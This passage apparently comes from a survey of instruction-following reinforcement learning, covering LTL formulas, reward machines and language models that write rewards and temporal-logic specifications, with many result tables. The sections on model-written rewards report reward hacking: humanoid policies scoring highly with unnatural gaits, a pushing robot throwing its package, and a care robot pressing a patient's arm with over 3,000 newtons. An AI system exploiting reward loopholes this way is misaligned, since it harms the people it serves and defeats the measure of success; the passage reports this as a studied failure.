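4. The agent typically earns 1 for completing the instruction and −1 for breaking it beyond repair.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the same network after every batch of runs, whatever their instructions were.

Once training is over, a new formula requires only the second and third steps.

This procedure does not require logic. An engineer could instead give the network the six weights of the drone's hand-written reward as input and train it on many settings of those weights. The owner could then change the penalty for O without retraining, but could not ask for p before q, because the reward's code fixes their order. Formulas, by contrast, make it easy to generate thousands of tasks that differ in structure, each with an automatic test of success.

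### A new formula from takeoff to landing

Suppose that the drone has trained on random instructions about p, q and O, but never on this one (leaving out the fuel rule):

¬in_O U (at_p ∧ (¬in_O U at_q))

The drone must reach p and then q, staying out of O until it reaches q. This restriction ends at q, so the flight succeeds at a definite moment.

One way to track the task is to rewrite the formula after every step. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza published the algorithm for this, called LTL progression, in 1996. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, set out the rules. Each proposition becomes true or false according to the labelling function, and "next a" becomes a. The rule for "until" is:

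prog(a U b) = prog(b) ∨ (prog(a) ∧ (a U b))

Either the drone fulfils b from this step on, or a holds now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step.

| Event | What remains of the formula | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Flies over open ground | The whole formula | 0 |
| Passes over q | The whole formula, because the drone has not yet been to p | 0 |
| Reaches p | ¬in_O U at_q | 0 |
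| Reaches q | True | 1 |
| Or: enters O on the way | False | −1 |

(At p, the rule strictly gives "¬in_O U at_q, or the original formula". The second part is redundant, because any flight that satisfies it also satisfies the first.)

The other way is to translate the formula into an automaton and search it for paths to success. Here the only path has two subgoals: reach p while avoiding O, then reach q while avoiding O. The drone has not seen this formula before, but it has practised both subgoals in other tasks. If there are several paths, the software uses the agent's learned estimates to pick the most promising one.

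Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) timed this process in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. Preparing a new formula took between 0.36 and 0.43 seconds, depending on its length, and each decision by the network took 0.2 milliseconds. Training had taken about half an hour in one environment and three hours in another. Changing the instruction is therefore fast for tasks like these, though very complex formulas could take far longer to translate.

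### What the policy knows about the task

LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the policy all of the formula that remains to be satisfied. It turns the formula into a graph, with a node for every proposition and operator, and a neural network encodes the graph as a list of numbers. The network has to learn by trial and error what "until" and "eventually" mean. The method also cannot train on endless tasks such as "always avoid O", because no finite run completes them and earns the reward.

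Later methods leave the meaning of the operators to the automaton.

| Method | What the policy receives about the task |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action (2021) | The whole remaining formula, as a graph |
| DeepLTL | The coming subgoals, each as a list of the combinations of propositions to reach and to avoid |
| GenZ-LTL | Only the current subgoal |
| StructLTL | The coming subgoals, each as a short formula to make true and another to keep false |

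Jackermeier and Abate presented the second method in *DeepLTL* (2024). Guo, Işık and colleagues responded in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) with GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy less information by showing it only one subgoal at a time. They reason that a policy trained on sequences of two or three subgoals may fail when it receives a sequence of six, a problem that cannot arise if the policy never sees a sequence.

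GenZ-LTL also simplifies the sensor readings. In the main test environment, ZoneEnv, a robot moves among randomly placed coloured zones and measures the distance to each colour with lidar, a laser range sensor. For the subgoal "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", the software gives the policy "reach" and "avoid" readings instead of separate readings for each colour. The "reach" readings are those for blue, and the "avoid" readings combine those for green and yellow by keeping the shorter distance in each direction.

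The third change concerns safety. DeepLTL treats the things to avoid as part of an objective, with a reward of −1 for a violation. Suppose that a short route takes 100 steps but has a 5% chance of a violation halfway, while a safe route takes 200 steps. With the discount factor of 0.998 that Guo and colleagues used in ZoneEnv, the returns are:

short: 0.95 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ − 0.05 × 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.73

safe: 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

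The agent prefers the risky route, although the formula favours the safe one. GenZ-LTL instead treats avoidance as a constraint. It learns a separate estimate of the worst future violation and looks for the fastest policy that keeps this estimate at a safe level wherever possible.

### Success and violation rates

Guo and colleagues tested the methods on four formulas from the DeepLTL paper and four longer ones of their own. One of the longer formulas requires the robot to visit blue, yellow, green and magenta in order, with different colours forbidden along the way. The first number in each cell is the share of runs that satisfied the formula, and the second is the share that violated it. The remaining runs did neither.

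| Robot and formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, DeepLTL's formulas | 57%, 17% | 91%, 4% | 99%, 1% |
| Simple robot, longer formulas | 12%, 17% | 87%, 3% | 98%, 1% |
| Four-legged robot, DeepLTL's formulas | Not tested | 9%, 23% | 95%, 4% |
| Four-legged robot, longer formulas | Not tested | 0%, 10% | 93%, 2% |

The most striking gap, 95% against 9%, is probably a poor measure of how well the methods follow formulas. The four-legged robot has eight joints to coordinate, and a run ends if the robot falls on its head. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepLTL handled this extra safety rule badly and so never properly learned to walk. With the simple robot, DeepLTL satisfied the same four formulas in 91% of runs.

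The safety constraint made a clearer difference on endless tasks. In one, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green without ever entering yellow or magenta. The runs were ten times as long as those in training, and GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 7% of them, compared with 39% for DeepLTL.

Performance on unfamiliar structures depends heavily on the encoding. LTL2Action fell from 57% to 12% on the longer formulas. RAD-embeddings, which encodes the whole automaton, fell from 94% to 70%. GenZ-LTL hardly changed, as expected from its design.

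### When one subgoal blocks another

Attending to one subgoal at a time fails when the order matters for reasons that are not in the formula. Jackermeier and colleagues built a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear for the rest of the run once the robot enters a purple zone. The robot can therefore follow an instruction to visit both colours in any order, F purple ∧ F green, only if it goes to green first.

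| Instruction | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green | 90% | 51% | 95% |
| Visit all four colours | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Visit purple, and also red, then yellow, then green without returning to red | 47% | 13% | 81% |

GenZ-LTL succeeded at the first task about as often as it would have by choosing at random between purple and green as the first colour. Its estimates cover only the current subgoal, and the two colours are equally easy to reach. The other two methods estimate the chance of completing a whole path, so they can learn that going to purple first makes the task impossible to complete. A drone would face the same problem if landing at p used up the battery it needed to reach q.

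GenZ-LTL has a remedy for subgoals that are impossible from the start. If the robot has not reached a subgoal within a time limit, the software tries another path through the automaton. This helps when the instruction is "a place that is both blue and green, or else magenta" and no blue and green zones overlap. It does not help when every path requires a green zone that has disappeared.

StructLTL, the method of Jackermeier and colleagues, also describes each subgoal more compactly. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the condition "a and not c" covers four combinations, since b and d can each be true or false. DeepLTL lists all four, while StructLTL uses the condition itself. The shorter description matters most in a simulated warehouse, where a robot can make three propositions true at once by carrying a crate and a vase while standing in a marked region. When the task was to take a crate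 to region B without putting it down on the way, StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs and DeepLTL in 67%. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6%, but it was run without its simplified sensor readings, which do not work for crates and regions.

In a further test, the robot trained on conditions with at most two propositions and then received some with three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. StructLTL was not always the best. On one warehouse task it succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 88% for DeepLTL and 93% for GenZ-LTL. In the coloured zones, GenZ-LTL also usually finished in fewer steps.

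Each team designed the tests on which its rival's method did worst, which were long sequences in one case and the disappearing zones in the other. The results are therefore better evidence of where each method fails than of which is best overall.

### New places and new propositions

All these policies can combine familiar propositions in new ways, but most cannot handle a new proposition. If the drone's owner adds a third landing site, r, the network has no encoding for at_r, and the owner must retrain it.

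GenZ-LTL partly overcomes this limit because its policy only has to handle "reach" and "avoid". Guo and colleagues added up to six colours that the robot had not encountered in training, and it satisfied between 91% and 94% of the instructions that used them, compared with 96% for the original four. But the robot detected the new colours with the same kind of lidar reading as the old ones. A rule about speed or heading would need a different kind of measurement, and Guo and colleagues call this case an open challenge.

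*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed propositions with templates that take numbers. The drone learns a single predicate, pos(x, y, z), instead of at_q and at_p, and the predicate is true at whatever coordinates the owner fills in. A small neural network for each predicate converts the coordinates into an encoding that takes the place of a fixed proposition's. Since nearby coordinates can have similar encodings, the policy can generalise to points it never trained on. Dividing space into cells with one proposition each, by contrast, quickly requires thousands of propositions.

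With this method, a pair of simulated drones satisfied various formulas about their positions in 84% to 96% of runs. A simulated robot arm that had to pick up coloured cubes and place them at given positions and angles succeeded in 76% to 97% of runs.

These results also depended on reward shaping. Without it, the arm's success rate was close to zero, because random movements almost never pick up the right cube and put it in the right place. Cloete and colleagues used potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy, but people had to supply a rough measure of closeness for each predicate. They also had to mark which facts persist while the robot works on something else. For example, a cube stays in the gripper as the arm moves, so the shaping first rewards grasping the cube and then rewards moving it to its destination. Simply taking the minimum of the two closeness scores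 would have guided the gripper to a spot between the cube and its destination.

The owner can therefore add site r by typing its coordinates. But the agent needs new training to follow an instruction to photograph a damaged roof, unless someone has already defined a predicate for damage and written the code that detects it.

### Learning to recognise the propositions

Hand-built labelling functions are a burden for every method above. Pannacci and colleagues let the agent learn one from images. They test this in a grid with an egg, a pickaxe, an apple, a door and lava, arranged differently in every run. The agent sees a picture of the grid and has a formula such as "reach the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, and never touch lava on the way", but nobody tells it which pictures show it standing on the egg.

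The rewards are the only clues to what the pictures show. If a run under this formula earns a reward of 1, its pictures must include the egg, the pickaxe and the door, in that order. One run leaves many possibilities open, but the training set contains 10,000 formulas that share the same five propositions, and few interpretations of the pictures fit the rewards for all of them. The software runs the pictures through a probabilistic version of the automaton, compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, and adjusts the image classifier to reduce the difference.

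In the grid, the classifier became reliable within the first 5% of training, and agents using it did about as well as agents given the true labels. On tasks with something to avoid, the average return was 0.990 with the classifier and 0.992 with the true labels, where 1 means success in every run. On longer formulas of this kind, the averages fell to 0.767 and 0.745, so the drop was due to the length of the formulas, not the images.

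In a second environment, with coloured circles on a plane, agents learned to visit the circles in order, but their average return was about zero when they also had to avoid a colour. Agents given the true labels did no better. The classifier was still more than 95% accurate, so recognising the propositions was not enough to make the task learnable.

The method reduces the work of labelling but does not remove it. It assumes that exactly one proposition is true at a time, and all the propositions in the tests concern the agent's location. It also needs a way to determine when a training run has earned its reward. In these experiments, the reward came from the true labels. For a real drone, a person might have to judge whole flights. That may be easier than writing code to detect each event, but an agent that needs millions of steps would require a great many judgements.

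### Changing what a proposition means

An owner may also want to keep the formula but change what counts as satisfying it. For example, "inspect the pipe" might mean a glance from a distance on an ordinary day and a close look after an alarm. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, point out that such a change normally requires retraining. The policy has learned to go to the places that used to make the proposition true.

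The SIAMS method also makes the criterion an input. For example, the labelling function for "read the meter" might return true if the robot is within c metres of the meter, and the owner can set c before each run. During training, the software varies both the formula and the criteria. The network receives the criterion for the next proposition and uses it to scale and shift the features it extracts from the camera image.

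In a simulated room, a robot had to reach boxes and read letters on the walls from a specified distance and angle. On tasks of up to six steps, it succeeded in 90% of runs on average, compared with 79% for the best competing method. A simulated arm with a camera, which had to inspect pipes from specified viewpoints, succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 47%. Training had to start with short tasks. When it included tasks of every length from the beginning, success fell to 8% in the room and 20% with the arm.

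All the formulas in these tests were chains of "eventually" operators, and none included anything to avoid. The owner still has to write an exact criterion for each proposition, which Hatanaka and colleagues describe as troublesome for people. They suggest natural language as a more convenient input, but warn that the same words may need different criteria at different times.

### From simulated zones to real requests

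All these experiments took place in simulators, including those with drones, robot arms and legged robots. The researchers also wrote all the test formulas, so the results do not show whether these agents can follow the changes that real owners want. The coloured zones have four propositions and the warehouse has five. Object positions changed from run to run, but the world worked the same way in training and testing.

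Within those limits, the evidence for the premise is strong. When a new request recombines things the agent already knows how to reach and avoid, the owner can change the formula and the agent can act on it in under a second. This requires longer initial training on many tasks, most of which the owner will never request. For a drone that flies one route for years, it would be simpler to train on that route alone.

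The premise is much weaker for requests outside the training vocabulary. For a request such as "stay out of the wind" or "don't frighten the horses", most of the work is defining the propositions. Writing the formula may then be easy, but the agent must still learn how its actions affect those propositions. PlatoLTL and SIAMS widen the vocabulary only along dimensions that someone chose before training.

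High average success also does not guarantee that the next formula will work. GenZ-LTL satisfied the longer formulas in 98% of runs, but only about half of its runs succeeded when purple zones made green ones disappear, and the owner can't tell these cases apart from the text of the instruction. The owner therefore needs to test each new formula in a simulator that contains such traps. Testing takes far less time than retraining, and it also helps the owner find mistakes in the formula quickly. But people can still miss their mistakes when feedback is quick, as happened with the goal-only programs in Ayalew and colleagues' study.

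## Language models as writers of rewards and specifications

A language model can write the drone's reward function, its logic formula or both from a description in English, so neither has to be easy for the owner to write. But the owner still has to convey what they want, and someone has to check that the model's version matches it. The choice between rewards and logic therefore depends mainly on which is easier for people and software to check.

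### Writing rewards by trial and error

Language models design rewards much as human experts do, by trying one, testing the trained agent and revising. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, illustrates it with a simulated robot arm that has to press a button:

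1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes eight reward functions in Python.
2. Software checks that the code runs.
3. The software trains a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. It measures how often each policy presses the button. The best of the eight succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
5. The model receives the best reward, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and revises it. The process then repeats.

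All eight rewards had passed the code check, so working code was no sign of a good reward.

The fourth step needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward under test. Eureka takes this measure from the benchmark. For the drone, the LTL formula could serve as the measure because it classifies every complete flight as a success or a failure. The language model would write the intermediate rewards, and the formula would determine which version to keep.

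A success rate can hide how the agent succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead.

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses videos to judge the trained robot. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, then scores each from 0 to 1 and explains the score. In one round, the robot moved a box by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" at 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It also changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the weaker of the two hands' contact readings. After that change, a robot that pushed with only its chest or one hand earned no reward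 for moving the box.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods with the benchmarks' detailed hand-written rewards. The first number in each cell is how well the robot followed the instruction, from 0 to 1, and the second is its success rate.

| Source of the reward | 12 tabletop tasks | 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.68, 74% | 0.25, 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87, 87% | 0.47, slightly above 42% |
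| RDA | 0.95, 90% | 0.70, 42% |

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the robots followed instructions, so the comparison does not show that people would prefer RDA's robots. It is also not a fair comparison between a person and a model, because each RDA search on the humanoid tasks trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, while nobody revised the hand-written rewards for the comparison. In one test, RDA's success rate fell from 100% to 20% when the model wrote one reward per round instead of eight.

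### What improves the search

Results from published systems of this kind are hard to compare because the systems use different language models, learning algorithms and feedback. The Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD) rebuilt 14 methods in a common framework and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method but one trained 40 policies per search.

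REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones into new candidates, did best overall. Only RDA beat it on any of the four task sets. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices one by one on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last version from training;
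- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- ranking rewards by how often the trained agent succeeds;
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

Neither giving the model tips on reward design nor keeping a larger population of rewards had a clear benefit. Human intuition about how to improve a reward search seems about as unreliable as human intuition about rewards. A short trial-and-error search over simple choices worked better, producing two new methods that ranked first and second.

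More rounds brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and in later rounds the language model mainly adjusted the weights. The rewards also did not become more like the benchmarks' own. On ten robot-arm tasks with four methods, the distance between them, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. A reward's closeness to the benchmark's hardly predicted how well its agent performed.

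The BIRD comparison used a single learning algorithm for each set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model-written rewards are overfit to that algorithm, as many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study were.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two raters, both BIRD authors, watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each agent had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

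| Set of tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations have different causes. In the care tasks, the raters often could not see whether the tool was touching the patient, so they gave credit for a plausible pose. On HumanoidBench, the scores were flawed. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

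The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. The raters agreed well on completion (0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). The result for the nine policies is more robust, since most people would agree that hopping backwards is not a normal walk.

People had written that reference reward, and most of the search methods used it to rank their candidates. The language model therefore revises its own reward until the agent scores well on the human-written one, even if the agent does so by exploiting loopholes. Those loopholes can lead to worse behavior than a strange gait. In one simulated care task, a robot that earned a high reference reward for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

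Replacing the score with a model's judgement of videos introduces other errors. The vision-language judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the humans. The judge was therefore least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, a distinction that later rounds of a search depend on.

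RDA's list of subtasks works like a rubric, a written list of criteria with a score for each. Developers also use rubrics as rewards when they train language models on questions that have no single right answer. A second model scores each answer against criteria such as "mentions the side effects", and the weighted total becomes the reward. A rubric is declarative, because it describes a good answer without saying how to produce one, and anyone who can read it can edit it. But it has no exact semantics, unlike a formula, which always gives the same result on the same trajectory. The score for "pushes the box smoothly" depends on how the grading model interprets the phrase, and the trained model learns to satisfy that grader. Because the reward is a weighted total, an answer with a dangerous omission can also make up the lost points on other criteria.

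### Reward machines from a description

RDA performed poorly when one stage of a task interfered with another. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input. A reward machine, the automaton that gives rewards for each stage of a task, already tracks this.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, use a language model to write the whole machine from a task description and a picture of the environment. The output has three parts:

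- the machine's states, transitions and rewards;
- a labelling function in Python that detects each event;
- a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up the blue key".

A second model criticises the first model's draft, and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can take over as critic at any point. During training, the policy receives the current instruction as a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. Instructions with similar meanings have similar encodings, so practice at fetching a red key also helps the policy fetch a blue one.

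GPT-4o wrote the reward machines for most of the experiments. Agents trained with them solved three long grid-world tasks involving keys and doors, while agents without them made no progress. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. The same algorithm made very little progress when rewarded only for the diamond. One agent also completed a new combination of familiar subtasks without more training. The main comparisons were with sparse rewards, exploration bonuses or a language model that acted directly, so they do not show whether a reward machine works better than a good hand-written reward or one from Eureka.

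Creus Castanyer and colleagues recorded where a person had to step in:

| Environment | Human correction |
|---|---|
| DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup (grid worlds) | None |
| UnlockPickup (grid world) | The machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key. A person asked for a transition back to the earlier stage. |
| KeyCorridor (grid world) | The rewards were too sparse. A person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors and entering new rooms. |
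| Craftium (the diamond task) | None |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | The robot learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the sizes of the rewards. |
| XLand-MiniGrid (1,000 generated tasks) | None. Another language model judged whether the machines were correct. |

The dropped key was the only mistake about the task. In KeyCorridor and Meta-World, the person had to improve the rewards, as a designer of ordinary reward functions would.

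Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their intermediate rewards do not change which policy is best if the final reward exceeds everything an agent can earn without finishing and no loop through the machine earns a positive total. In UnlockPickup, for example, the agent gains 0.1 for picking up the key and loses 0.1 for dropping it.

These conditions are not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose a machine gives the drone 0.3 points for reaching q and 1 point for completing the task. One policy completes half of its flights and crashes before q in the rest, so it averages 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 points. Another always reaches q but completes only 45% of its flights, so it averages 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 points. The second policy has the higher return although it completes the task less often. Both conditions still hold, because no loop earns anything and 1 is more than 0.3. Potential-based shaping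 would avoid the problem by taking back the 0.3 points at the end of the run.

### Labels from a vision-language model

ARM-FM's labelling functions rely on the simulator's internal data, which a robot with only a camera does not have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to answer questions such as "Is the drawer open?" about camera images. The same open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, writes the propositions and the reward machines.

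The researchers had the language model write ten machines for each of 12 tasks and compared them with machines written by experts. Of the 120 machines, 114 accepted the same sequences of events as the expert version, and the other six were malformed. When they supplied the propositions, all 120 were correct.

Those results depended on having the model write a small machine for each independent part of a task and having software combine them. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were correct. It failed every time on three robot-arm tasks whose parts the robot could do in more than one order, such as opening a drawer and a window.

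Nobody corrected the generated machines, but Parac and Ardon trained their policies with the experts' machines and propositions, so they did not test the whole process from an English sentence to a trained robot. People also described each environment and its physical constraints. The method needs some correctly labelled trajectories to estimate how often the vision-language model is wrong.

Its accuracy varied widely. In a grid world, it labelled 99.6% of cases correctly. In the robot-arm environment, only 59% of its labels for whether the window was fully open were correct. Always answering "no" would have been correct for 64% of frames, because the window was fully open in the other 36%.

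A single false label can move an ordinary reward machine to the wrong stage. RM-VLM therefore keeps a probability for each stage and updates it using known facts about the environment. In one of the grid worlds, every object has both a colour and a shape, so if the model outputs "red" but no shape, the label is probably wrong. In a worked example, RM-VLM puts the probability that the robot has reached a red object at 6% when the model outputs "red" alone, and at 84% when it outputs "red" and "circle" together.

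The table shows success rates for the robot arm. The middle column shows the best result from methods without a reward machine. Some of these methods used the vision-language model to judge the whole task.

| Task | RM-VLM | Best method without a reward machine | RM-VLM with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 53% | 10% | 97% |
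| Put a cube in the drawer | 87% | 6% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 73% | 2% | 72% |

Asking about one fact at a time and storing the answers in the machine clearly worked better than asking about the whole task. Bad labels did serious harm only in the second task, where the robot has to detect that the drawer and window are closed. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the vision-language model's labels, but it did worse on the two tasks with the cube.

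### From English to temporal logic

The 120 correct machines suggest that a 2026 model can reliably formalise short robot tasks once the propositions are fixed. Real documents are harder to formalise, though many of the published figures come from older models.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Without examples in the prompt, it translated 49 of them correctly (44%). One typical error was to treat "unless" as a simple negation. The drone's owner might say "stay away from p unless you have been to q". The same error would produce this formula:

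G(¬at_q → ¬at_p)

It allows the drone to be at p only while it is also at q, which means never. A correct translation is:

(¬at_p U at_q) ∨ G ¬at_p

The second half covers flights that never reach q.

Small words also led to errors in translations into signal temporal logic. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signal that "remains" below 0.3 between one and three time units later. A fine-tuned version of the small model Llama 3 8B translated this as "eventually" instead of "always". In another formula, it left out the condition that a car be in reverse, so the formula required the rear brake signal for any obstacle behind the car.

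Fang and colleagues trained the model further, and it reached 68% accuracy on one set of sentences and 60% on another, compared with 47% and 23% for an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Their measure compares symbols, so a correct formula can score lower because it is written differently. In a sample of 100 formulas from the improved model, they found 15 errors in operators, 18 in numbers and 6 in propositions, plus 14 cases of redundancy. The further training used a reward with four hand-weighted terms, the largest weight being on matching the length of the correct formula.

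A formula with the correct structure is still wrong if its propositions refer to the wrong things. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tests three steps together: finding the phrases that describe propositions, matching them to things in a particular world, and building the formula. The best of three systems got between 46% and 60% of the formulas right, depending on the world. The weak step was matching, which for the drone would mean working out that "the old warehouse" is region O.

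Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "The two drones can reach q", for example, could mean that each can do it alone or that they can do it together. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers translation into a logic for what groups of agents can achieve. Accuracy was 85% to 88% for sentences with one reading but fell sharply for ambiguous ones, where the systems often gave only one of the two readings. A more capable model may notice the ambiguity, but it has to ask the user which reading is meant because the sentence doesn't contain that information.

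Interactive tools let people correct such mistakes. With *nl2spec* (2023), the language model first lists which piece of the formula corresponds to which phrase. For the drone, it might pair "never enter O" with ¬in_O. The user can change that piece to G ¬in_O, and the software translates the sentence again with the correction. The user doesn't have to rewrite the whole formula but must notice that "always" is missing. For small models, *LTLGuard* (2026) adds a grammar that rules out invalid formulas and retrieves similar examples for the prompt. Both additions improved the translations, but a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning.

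Newer models reduce the work people have to do but don't eliminate it. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model attempted each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants in a process that people supervise.

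One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If two of the five formulas for a requirement are right, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@3 is 0.9 and pass@5 is 1. Supervision matters because the higher figures are useful only to someone who can tell which formulas are right.

### Checking what the model wrote

A specification is arguably easier to audit than reward code. The drone's formula fits on one line, its automaton has four states, and their requirements do not depend on the map, the discount factor or the learning algorithm. RDA's revised code for the package task, by contrast, includes a term for pushing at a speed close to 0.4, another for keeping the box steady, and the multiplication by hand contact. A reader can understand every line and still not know whether the robot will push the box or lean on it, because that depends on which behaviour earns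 the highest total reward.

Software can also do more with a specification than with reward code. Roy and Huang's method for learning formulas from examples can compare two formulas and produce a flight that satisfies only one of them. Finding out how two versions of reward code differ in practice usually means training an agent on each. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that formal verification could also help to correct generated reward machines automatically.

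The main objection is that people misread formulas, so even a short one doesn't help an owner much if they can't tell what it allows. Siu and colleagues found such misreadings even among participants familiar with formal methods.

A language model can explain its formula in English, as Newcomb and Ochoa asked theirs to do, but the explanation may describe the owner's sentence instead of the formula. If the model writes ¬in_O and explains it as "the drone must never enter O", the owner can't tell from the explanation that the formula lacks an "always". Fixed templates for each operator are safer because they depend only on the formula. They would turn ¬in_O into something like "at the first step, the drone is not in O", which at least looks odd. But plain English did not help Siu and colleagues' participants, so showing the owner a flight that crosses O and still satisfies the formula would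 probably work better.

The formula or automaton is also only part of what the model writes. Someone could approve a machine with the event "window fully open" and never learn that the labels for that event are wrong in 41% of frames. The robot arm that grasped objects without moving them shows that the rewards on a machine's transitions also need checking.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe their machines as easy for people to inspect and refine, but they did not test this with users. They record several errors that were found and fixed, but not how long this took or whether a person without their expertise would have found the same errors. In the BIRD study, the raters watched the agents instead of reading the code, so the rewards did not get a comparable audit.

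Watching the trained agent can reveal errors in a reward, a formula or a labelling function. In BIRD, it also revealed problems in the tests, such as camera angles that hid the result from the vision-language judge. But it can reveal only errors that affect the runs someone watches.
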